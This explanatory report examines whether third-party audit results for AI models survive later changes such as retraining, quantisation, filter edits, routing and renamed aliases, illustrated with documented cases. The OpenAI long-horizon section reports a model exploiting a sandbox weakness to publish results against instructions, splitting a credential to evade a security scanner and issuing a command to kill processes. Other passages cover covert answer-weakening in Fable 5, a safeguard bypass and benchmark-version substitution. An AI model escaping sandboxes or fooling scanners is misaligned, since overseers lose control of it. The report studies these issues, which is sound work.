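# Changes to AI models after a third-party audit and whether the audit result still holds

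## What an audit result covers and what can change after it

In a third-party audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, a body independent of the developer assesses the model alone, a system that contains it or the company behind it against stated claims or criteria. Regulators, insurers and business customers use these audits when they cannot test a model themselves. But an auditor tests one configuration on certain dates, and the company that runs the model can retrain it, compress it, rewrite its instructions or replace it a week later. Some of these changes invalidate the audit result, and people outside the company often cannot tell whether that has happened.

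In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want every audit report to include the conditions under which its conclusions are valid. An audit certificate is a short published statement that the audited object met stated criteria, with any conditions and period of validity. The provider is the company that serves the model to others, and is usually also its developer. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own product or decisions, such as a bank that screens loan applications with a rented model. The deployer relies on the certificate, but the provider controls most of what could make it false.

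### What the auditor tested

The narrowest thing an audit can cover is a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) at one moment. A correct finding about a checkpoint stays true of that file, because a saved file does not change by itself. Most people, however, use a served model, which combines the checkpoint with a serving stack. The serving stack is everything between the weights and the user, including numerical precision, safety filters, tools and default settings.

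A served model can differ greatly from its underlying checkpoint. Nachez reports in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic launched two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on one underlying model in June 2026. According to Anthropic, they differ only in their safeguards, with some safety filters lifted for Mythos 5, which is available to a restricted group of cyber defenders. An auditor who found that Fable 5 blocks a request for attack code would have learned little about whether Mythos 5 blocks it too.

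An audit of a whole system has a still wider scope. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) defines the object of evaluation as a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, controls and operating context. His example is a hypothetical agent that issues refunds. An auditor might check that the server rejects any refund above the limit, whatever the model writes. That finding would still hold if the model's weights changed, but a careless edit to the payment software could make it false.

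Finally, an auditor can examine a company's practices, such as who may approve a release, how staff protect the weights, and what the safety policy commits the company to. Brundage and colleagues consider this the most important level because a developer runs many models at once. A favourable finding about the flagship product can be correct but still mislead if the company also runs a riskier version internally.

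### Changes from the weights outward

Further training changes a model's weights. A developer might train an audited model on more customer-service conversations to make it refuse less often, and also weaken its refusals of the dangerous requests that the auditor tried. The developer has records of the training, but a customer learns of the change only if the provider announces it or gives the model a new name.

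The developer may also release a different checkpoint from the one the auditor tested. Auditors who work before launch test the version available at the time, and the released version may have gained a capability that the tested one lacked, such as a hacking skill. The developer knows whether the two versions are the same, but the auditor needs some way to compare them. Even a careful report can leave unclear which version a result describes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of disclosure by nine model providers and seven hosting companies, credits Anthropic with stating that it evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. The survey adds that some of the dangerous-capability figures are maxima across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the maximum is cautious, but that figure may not describe the released model.

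Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and money. The rounding errors are small, but they can change a model's answer when two options have close scores. If a model scores "refuse" at 2.31 and "comply" at 2.29, an error of 0.03 is enough to reverse the answer. Outsiders mostly do not know what precision a host uses. Of the seven hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's survey, only Together AI published it for each model.

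The remaining changes can leave the weights unchanged. One is a change to the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's text. OpenAI's *Model release notes* record a system prompt update on 22 January 2026 that changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant but kept the model's name. An instruction to be warmer could also make a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief, which matters if an auditor had measured that tendency. Users see the system prompt only if the provider publishes it.

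Safety filters are usually separate, smaller models that read requests or answers and block some of them. A provider can loosen a filter by changing a single threshold, which lets more harmful answers through. Users notice individual refusals but cannot see the threshold. Filtering can also depend on which company sells access to the model. For example, Microsoft's Azure service by default applies content filtering to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not.

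The deployer often makes changes to tools and retrieval (looking up documents while the model works), so the deployer may know more about these changes than the provider does. An auditor might find that an assistant with no internet access never leaks customer data. That finding may no longer hold once the assistant can search the web, because a hostile page can feed it instructions. Such changes can happen quickly. OpenAI's *Changelog* announced in October 2026 that customers of its agent-building service can replace the full list of tools during a running session.

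Routing determines which model answers a request. Suppose an audited service sends 90 per cent of questions to a strong model that errs 2 per cent of the time and the rest to a cheaper one that errs 8 per cent of the time. The overall error rate is 2.6 per cent. If the provider changes the split to 60 and 40 per cent, the rate rises to 4.4 per cent, although neither model has changed. Some providers tell users about particular cases, as Anthropic does when it sends a blocked Fable 5 request to its Opus 4.8 model, according to 9to5Google. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that reports the route in the responses of its application programming interface (API), through which other software calls a model.

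The provider can also put a different model behind an unchanged name, and then any audited property may differ. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten documented releases in nineteen months. Deployers could learn of these changes from DeepSeek's release notes, but not from the name.

### Names that stay fixed and names that move

A snapshot is a model name meant to refer to one fixed version. An alias is a name that the provider may redirect to newer versions. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common programming faults, gives gpt-4o-2024-11-20 as an example of a snapshot and gpt-4o as an example of an alias, and advises developers to use the snapshot name and record it.

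You can't reliably tell from a model's name whether the model behind it can change. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot. OpenAI calls chat-latest a "snapshot" in the same changelog entries where it promises to update the underlying model regularly, and it updated that model in August, October and November 2026. All nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey offer some form of versioned name, but only two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

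*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a study of fairness audits, distinguishes two processes that can make an audit result out of date. Version drift is a change in how the provider serves a model while the name still refers to the same model, such as a new filter, system prompt or default setting. Product drift is the replacement, redirection or retirement of the model that the name refers to. Further training under an unchanged name also counts as product drift, because the name then refers to new weights. A release checkpoint that differs from the audited one fits neither definition, because the public name never referred to the audited weights.

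A snapshot protects a deployer against redirection but does little against version drift. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model name but says other parts can change, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the rules for picking each next word). *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which compares people's ratings of fixed models over time, tracked the length of each model's answers as a sign of such changes. This check would catch a new output limit but could easily miss a filter that blocks one more kind of request.

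Product drift tends to have a date, so an auditor can plan for it. Facchini coded 43 passages from six companies' documents and found dated redirections and shutdowns. An auditor can't plan for unannounced infrastructure changes in this way. OpenAI, for instance, states only that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and that these changes can affect outputs.

### How long a result holds

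The temporal validity of an audit result is the period during which it accurately describes the system in use. This differs from the period of validity printed on a certificate, which someone chooses in advance. For example, New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year, but if the provider alters the model in the second month, the result's temporal validity may end then, ten months before the city stops accepting the audit.

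A change to a model invalidates an audit conclusion only if it is material, meaning large enough, or of such a kind, that nobody can rely on the conclusion without new evidence. Whether a change is material depends on the conclusion. For example, loosening a filter may invalidate a finding about what the public can get out of the model, but it doesn't affect a finding about what the weights can do without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate specify the model version, safety configuration and deployment pathway it is based on, along with criteria for when a change requires re-evaluation. They also concede that the field has no agreed threshold for such changes.

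Abraham and Bucknall draft a scheme for what a provider must do after different kinds of change. A large shift in measured capability or in refusals, or the appearance of a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. Smaller measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and an edit to a component such as a prompt or filter would require a logged disclosure. They present their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. The requirement for full re-evaluation is somewhat circular, since a provider must run a good part of the evaluation to learn whether it needs one. The duty to log component edits avoids this problem because the provider always knows when it has made one, but a log does not show whether the edit did any harm.

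Srivastava proposes a scheme to limit how much evidence each change invalidates. Every piece of evidence carries the configuration it came from, an expiry date and a list of the parts it depends on, and a change invalidates only the evidence that depends on the altered part. A new system prompt for the refund agent would then invalidate the tests of its conversation but not the test of the server's refund limit. This is sensible if the lists are complete, but they may not be. Brundage and colleagues warn that components that are safe separately can be unsafe when combined. Srivastava also notes that the scheme has not been empirically validated.

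For company practices, the test of whether a change is material has to be applied to documents. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed edits to developers' safety policies, treats a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses or the consequences. Replacing "will" with "aim to" is therefore a material change, while renumbering the sections is not.

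### Why the provider made the change

Two changes with the same effect on an audit result can need different responses. Often the audit itself leads to the change, because the auditor finds a weakness and the developer repairs it. The report then describes a model that is no longer offered. Nobody should discourage such repairs, but the auditor needs to test them and check that they have not broken something else. A routine update mainly requires notice and a record of versions, so that deployers know when to repeat their tests.

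Accidental changes need to be detected, because the provider may not know about them either. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. After the fix, visual accuracy scores measured while the bug was active were too low for the repaired service.

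Asking for better notices does not help when a provider hides a change. That requires evidence that does not depend on the provider's word, along with penalties. Outsiders will often struggle to prove intent, because a missing notice can result from carelessness as well as deceit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites a study of Facebook in 2020 during which the algorithm under study changed without notice.

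### Three questions about any change

After any change to a model, a person who holds an audit result needs to know whether the model is still the one that was audited, whether it still has the audited property, and whether an outsider can tell. Knowing one of these does not settle the others.

In an invented example, an auditor sends a model called Alder 1,000 requests for help with malicious software. The model refuses 800, a safety filter stops 180 of the other 200, and the auditor records on the certificate that Alder blocks 98 per cent. Five things might happen after the audit.

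| Change to Alder | Same object? | Does the 98 per cent hold? | Can an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for better French, with refusals unaffected | No, new weights | Yes | Only by testing, unless the developer announces it |
| Filter loosened to stop 100 of the 200 | Same checkpoint, different served model | No, it falls to 90 per cent | By repeating the requests |
| Announced redirection of the name to a successor | No | Unknown until somebody tests it | The switch, yes; its effect, no |
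| Web search added, with refusals unaffected | Same checkpoint, different system | Yes | Yes, if the provider lists the tool |
| Filter loosened for everyone except the auditor | Same checkpoint, different served model | Not for the public | Not from the auditor's account |

Loosening the filter cuts the share of harmful requests it stops from 98 to 90 per cent, so the number that get through rises from 20 to 100 in 1,000. Checking that the weights are identical would not detect this change. Repeating the requests would, but the provider's terms may not allow it. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly extend to it. None of the nine offered a public way to confirm that an API response came from the version in the safety report.

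Even when a test is repeated, a single total can hide changes in its parts. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a fixed model's answers in June and August and found that one component of its bias had halved while a related one had not changed. In Alder's case, the model might refuse fewer requests while the filter caught more. The total would stay at 98 per cent, but it would fall if somebody switched the filter off.

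Adding web search leaves the certificate true but creates a risk that it doesn't cover. Alder still blocks 98 per cent of the auditor's requests, but it can now take instructions from web pages, which the auditor had no reason to test. And if the provider keeps the strict filter only for the auditor's account, weekly retests will still show 98 per cent even though other users no longer have that filter.

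## Documented cases of models that changed after being tested

Public records of six cases between December 2024 and July 2026 are detailed enough to compare the model that was tested with the different version that people later used. Not all of these cases involved an audit. In some, only the developer had tested the model, and a public leaderboard checks far less than an auditor would.

These six cases came to light because the developer disclosed something or users noticed a large difference. Small, unannounced changes would not be recorded this way, so the cases can't show how often test results go out of date. Measuring that requires testing the same service repeatedly, as Facchini did. The cases do include dates, explanations and sometimes scores, which is enough to sort them roughly into repairs, routine updates, accidents and undisclosed substitutions. None is a clear example of an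 undisclosed substitution, but a successful one would not appear in the record.

### A preview and a product with the same name

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI models. In December 2024 it tested a new OpenAI reasoning model, o3, on 100 private puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported scores of 75.7 per cent with 6 attempts at each puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024. OpenAI chose both settings. At estimated retail prices, the 1,024-attempt setting cost $4,560 a puzzle, so few customers would have used it.

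OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was not the one ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize added a note to its original post on 16 April and published a re-test six days later in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| Version | Setting | Result on the 100 private puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% |
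| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53%, with 7 unanswered puzzles counted as wrong |
| Released o3, April 2025 | High reasoning effort | No official score; 37 puzzles answered, 82% of them correctly |

With 100 puzzles, chance typically moves a score near 50 per cent by about 5 points, so it is unlikely to explain a fall of 23 points or more. However, the settings differed, because "low" meant few attempts in December and a short period of reasoning in April. In the high-effort run, the released model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and solved about 30 of them, so a complete run could have scored anything from 30 to 93 per cent. ARC Prize expected a complete run to score lower than 82 per cent, because the puzzles that came back first were also the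 ones the model tended to get right, and it kept the partial result off its leaderboard.

OpenAI explained the difference by saying that the released model could also process images, had less computing power available for each answer, and had extra training for chat and product use. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI also described the released model as smaller, with a different architecture. The preview had been trained on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles, while OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI. Because so much changed at once, nobody can tell from these scores how much each change contributed. For someone deciding whether to buy o3, it was enough to know that the December figures did not describe the released model.

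This was a routine product change, and OpenAI confirmed it at launch. But for almost four months, the only ARC Prize scores under the name "o3" were for a model that was never released to the public.

### The Llama 4 ranking

Arena, then called Chatbot Arena or LMArena, is a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into scores, much as chess federations rate players from their games. Meta launched its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025. The launch text, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes on his weblog, credited "an experimental chat version" with an Arena score of 1417. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

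Many users assumed that the ranked model was the one Meta had released. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that they soon noticed the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the site. Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. In its statement, which Willison reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

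Arena then tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The article notes that many scores on the list differ only marginally, so the thirty-place drop may overstate the difference. Style probably accounts for part of the gap, since the experimental version fell from second to fifth when Arena adjusted its ranking for the length and formatting of answers. But fifth is far above 32nd, so either the two versions differed in more than style or the adjustment misses much of what voters liked.

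Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, attributed reports of uneven quality to hosting services that had not finished setting up the new models. He also denied that Meta had trained on test sets. Set-up problems may well explain some poor early experiences with Llama 4, but they don't explain the ranking, because Meta acknowledged that it had used a different version for that.

The strongest evidence about intent came in January 2026 from Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him telling the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This supports the view that the choice was deliberate, but it is one departing executive's account, and Meta's own announcement had used the word "experimental". "Substitution with inadequate disclosure" seems a fair description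 of what Meta did.

A provider can also inflate a score by testing many variants and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a typical error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, by chance alone.

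Arena disputes how much this matters. It replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit variants. It also argued that the advantage is small (about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes) and disappears as new votes come in. Some of the study's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena has its own reputation to protect. Arena is right that new votes correct a lucky early score, but only if those votes are for the released model. If the provider releases a different model, more votes for the tested version make that version's score more precise but don't measure the released one.

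Singh and colleagues also observed that the ranked version of a model was not guaranteed to match the one available through the public API, and Arena did not contest this in its reply. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required written confirmation that a model tested before release was identical to the one the provider would release.

A small difference in score is weak evidence that a model was substituted. When Singh and colleagues submitted the same checkpoint twice, it scored 1069 and 1054, and Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped. A released model that scores 15 points below the tested one could therefore be the same model. The change to Llama 4 was easy to detect because its style was visibly different.

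### An update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update before the end of the month.

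OpenAI ran the pre-launch tests itself. It said that its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, had generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the launch. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the episode, nobody had told the testers to look for sycophancy.

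OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. If so, the A/B test had the same weakness as the training, because both relied on what users liked. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts' impressions. That is easier to see afterwards, and a company that blocked a release whenever a few testers felt uneasy would release very little.

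The record suggests that the GPT-4o update was routine and its effect accidental. No one has shown that OpenAI concealed a known fault. Even a prompt re-test might not have caught the problem. If an outside auditor had tested GPT-4o for factual accuracy and dangerous advice in March and repeated the same tests on 26 April, the model could have passed both times, because a re-audit finds a new fault only if one of its tests measures the property that changed.

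Withdrawing an update, unlike patching it, can make earlier audit results valid again without new tests, if the provider restores exactly the earlier version with the same settings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI announced a rollback, to be followed by changes to training and system prompts, so the old results would have been valid again only for a short time.

### Two changes to Claude Fable 5

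Anthropic changed the safeguards on Fable 5 twice within a month of its launch on 9 June 2026. It announced both changes, each time after outside pressure.

The first concerned requests for help with cutting-edge AI development. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics found a paragraph about them in the system card, the 319-page safety document published with the model. Fable 5 would detect such requests and give weaker answers without telling the user. Under its limits on cybersecurity and biology, requests were instead passed openly to a less powerful model.

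Anthropic defended the restriction as a way to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms" and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage", and Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, complained of losing access "in an under the table fashion". A day after launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

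A secretly weakened answer is worse for testing than a refusal, because a tester can count refusals but a weakened answer looks like the model's best effort. Someone who measured Fable 5's skill at AI research on launch day could have badly underestimated it without realising. The 0.03 per cent figure does little to rule this out, because it is a share of all traffic, and a test of AI research might consist almost entirely of the affected requests.

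Anthropic disclosed the rule in the system card but concealed each use of it, so this case does not fully fit any of the four kinds. An auditor who had read the whole card would have known to ask for access without the limits.

The second change was a repair to Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way around them and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

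Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July with a new safety filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic attributes the repair to the filter and mentions no retraining, so the weights probably did not change, though Anthropic does not say so outright.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong", but gives none of their scores. Tom's Hardware also reports, in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended. Outside testing before and after a repair is desirable, but without the scores a customer can't tell how much the new filter improved on the old one.

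Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor, because its staff found that all eight other models they tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, an earlier finding that Fable 5 withholds the exceptional hacking skill of Mythos 5 would still hold after the Amazon report. The report does contradict any broader finding that Fable 5 refuses to look for vulnerabilities. The government was worried enough to act, and the industry had no agreed scale for the severity of a bypass, as Anthropic noted when it proposed one.

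The 99 per cent figure applies to one technique, which the new filter was trained to stop. A useful re-test would include variations on it, such as the same request in another language or split across several messages. It would also cover ordinary work, because Anthropic admits that the new filter flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a software company that had measured Fable 5's debugging skill in June would have had good reason to measure it again in July.

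Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* notes that evaluators also often test variants without the released model's guardrails. If Fable 5's weights stayed the same, the new filter does not affect any results from tests of such variants.

### A model that OpenAI paused and retrained

The last case concerns an OpenAI model, unavailable to the public, that was built to work on its own for very long periods. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. While employees were using it under monitoring, it began to do things that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the problems and the repair.

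In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions, which were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The sandbox blocked outside access, and earlier models had given up at this point. This model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted its results publicly.

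In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using an access credential to recover other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential into two fragments and reassembled them at runtime, so the scanner never processed the whole credential. A test that checks each action separately could easily miss this, because each step can look harmless.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited internal access several weeks before publishing its account on 20 July, and had seen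 no serious circumvention in that time.

The repair changed both the weights and the serving stack, so earlier test results needed to be checked against both changes. The replay is only modest evidence that the repair worked. OpenAI gives no catch rates, names no outside evaluator, and acknowledges that the model may not attempt the same misbehaviour on a second run. If the problem doesn't recur in a replay, the repair may have worked, or the model may not have attempted the misbehaviour that time. OpenAI also assigned the severity ratings itself. One "low-severity" miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which timed out before it did any damage.

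OpenAI presents the episode as a success for gradual deployment, because limited use exposed problems that no fixed set of tests had anticipated. That is a fair point, and Transformer agrees that the company paused the model though the law did not require it to. But Transformer criticises the timing of the disclosure. By its count, OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after celebrating the same model's mathematical result without mentioning any misbehaviour.

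OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cited it. They could check that the method worked, but they could not tell from the post that the model had broken out of its sandbox to publish it.

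## Repeating the same audit on deployed models

Repeating an audit is the most direct way to find out how long its result lasts. The auditor keeps the prompts, settings and scoring rules fixed and varies only the date or the model version. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the model or the way the provider serves it has probably changed.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so repeated audits can give different results even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of 1,000 harmful requests on Monday and 88 per cent on Tuesday. An unchanged model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. A good design therefore includes a replicate, another run after a short interval, to measure ordinary variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls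 a comparison between two samples from the same model a null test. It also says that any study that finds no change should state how large a change it could have missed.

News events can also change a model's answers. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put more than 12,000 election questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They separated questions whose answers might follow the news from questions whose answers should stay the same, because a change in the second group probably comes from a change to the model. They found both gradual drift and abrupt shifts, often mild but persistent across questions. Some of these changes coincided with announced updates, while others had no known explanation.

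### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

The first version of the paper tested only primes. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) reports that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so its accuracy collapsed on primes but not on composites. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, which produced the figures above. The new results support the critics about June, when GPT-4 called about 99 per cent of the numbers composite,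 but fit their claim about March less well. GPT-4 scored 84 per cent on the balanced set in March, whereas a model that always guessed "prime" would score 50 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of capability. In Chen and colleagues' coding test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. When they stripped out the extra text, the share that passed instead rose from 52 to 70 per cent. An auditor who kept the original scoring rule would have reported a decline in a model that had become better at writing code.

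Chen and colleagues also measured how much GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey varied between two runs of the same version. The runs disagreed on 2.8 per cent of answers for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version, whereas 27 per cent of answers changed between the two versions. But both versions were available under separate labels at the time, so the study compared a model with its replacement and couldn't show whether a model changes while its label stays the same.

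### The same funding decision, 248,400 times

Facchini tested whether an audit result still holds by running the same audit in three rounds. Each prompt told a model to act as an experienced venture capitalist, described a start-up and its founder, and asked whether to invest and how many euros. In the basic version, the start-up sold an AI language-learning tool.

Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. There were 36 names, three female and three male for each of six origin groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest had attended the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Combining every name with every university gives 216 profiles. Facchini submitted each one 25 times, so a single run of one model took 5,400 calls.

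The first round, on 14 September 2025, covered four models. The second, on 14 September 2026, covered six. The third, on 18 and 19 October 2026, tested six models on six different start-up pitches. The October runs of the original pitch also served as a repeat of the second round, five weeks later.

#### One name, a year apart

By September 2026, only one of the four original models, the dated OpenAI snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under its old name through the same service. The prompt files from the two years are byte-for-byte identical, so a change in wording can't explain a change in the answers.

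Facchini reports each bias as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of the individual amounts. In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders, and d was 0.47. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen founder from an elite university would have received more than a randomly chosen founder from another university about 63 per cent of the time. A year later d was 0.37, which corresponds to about 60 per cent.

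| GPT-4.1's bias, as Cohen's d | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite over non-elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female over male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French over White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese over US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British over US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Facchini tested nine such contrasts, including those for the other four origin groups. A joint test for change across all nine gave p = 0.005, meaning an unchanged model would produce differences this large about once in 200 tries.

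The evidence for any single contrast is weaker. Each name appears in 150 calls, so if GPT-4.1 tends to give "Molly Smith" more money, all 150 of her amounts will be higher. An analysis that counts every call separately could mistake this quirk for a bias towards women or White Americans. Name-level testing treats each of the 36 names as one independent piece of evidence, so it shows whether a result would probably hold with other names. Facchini also corrected for the number of comparisons, because nine independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have a 37 per cent chance of at least one false positive.

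After both precautions, no single contrast had changed significantly. The corrected p-value was 0.131 for French names and 0.585 for elite education. The elite effect may still have changed, because at name level the test could reliably detect only changes of 0.18 or more, and the observed change was 0.10.

The October replicate makes a real change over the year more plausible, since the elite effect moved by only about 0.01 in five weeks. Facchini calculates that the one-year change was ten times larger, but sampling noise alone would typically separate two runs with this many calls by about 0.03, so three or four to one is a fairer comparison. For female founders, however, the effect moved as much in five weeks as it had in a year.

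#### Successors with a different bias

When a model is retired, its deployer usually moves to the successor. Facchini compared four models with their replacements and found that the overall pattern of bias differed in all four pairs.

| Original and successor | Elite advantage in euros | Elite advantage as d |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966, then 24,987 | 0.37, then 0.34 |
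| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | 32,141, then 21,051 | 0.42, then 0.41 |
| DeepSeek: V3.1 and V4 Pro | 31,421, then 75,055 | 0.24, then 0.77 |
| Mistral: Large 2411 and Large 2512 | 24,084, then 19,691 | 0.23, then 0.51 |

These averages count a rejected founder as receiving nothing. Mistral's advantage shrank in euros but more than doubled when measured as d, because the new model's amounts varied much less. An auditor would therefore have recorded an improvement using euros but a worsening using d.

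DeepSeek's new model was less biased in how much money it gave founders but more biased in which founders it funded. Among founders who received money, the elite advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the share of founders funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Auditors required to check only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported a large improvement, even though the new model rejected non-elite founders far more often than elite ones.

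Facchini tested both models on the same day only for the OpenAI pair. For the other three pairs, the original model's results date from 2025 and the successor's from 2026, so changes in how the models were served over that year could explain part of the difference. The combined difference is still what matters to a deployer who switches models after a year.

#### Six different start-ups

The third study tested whether the elite effect depended on the language-learning pitch. Six models judged six start-ups, including a bookkeeping tool, a physiotherapy app and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. The effect held at name level in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol, including the climate start-up, where the effect was close to zero (d = −0.01).

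The size of the effect was less stable than its direction, varying across pitches by a factor of 2.7 for Mistral and 1.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. An auditor who tested one pitch could get the direction of a bias right but estimate its size on the next pitch poorly.

### How far Facchini's evidence goes

Facchini attributes the change in GPT-4.1 to version drift but calls this an interpretation. An auditor who sees only outputs can't tell a new filter or default setting from an unannounced replacement of the model under the same name.

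The records for 2025 are also incomplete. Many providers' responses include a served-model string, which names the model that supposedly answered, but Facchini's software did not save it in the first round. Billing records support the identity of the other three models. For GPT-4.1, the only model in the year-on-year comparison, Facchini's only evidence is the program that requested it. This is a weakness, though the missing string would only have been OpenAI's own statement of what it had served. Such a string also guarantees little. Claude Fable 5.1's string stayed the same over five weeks while its elite effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that survived name-level testing and correction.

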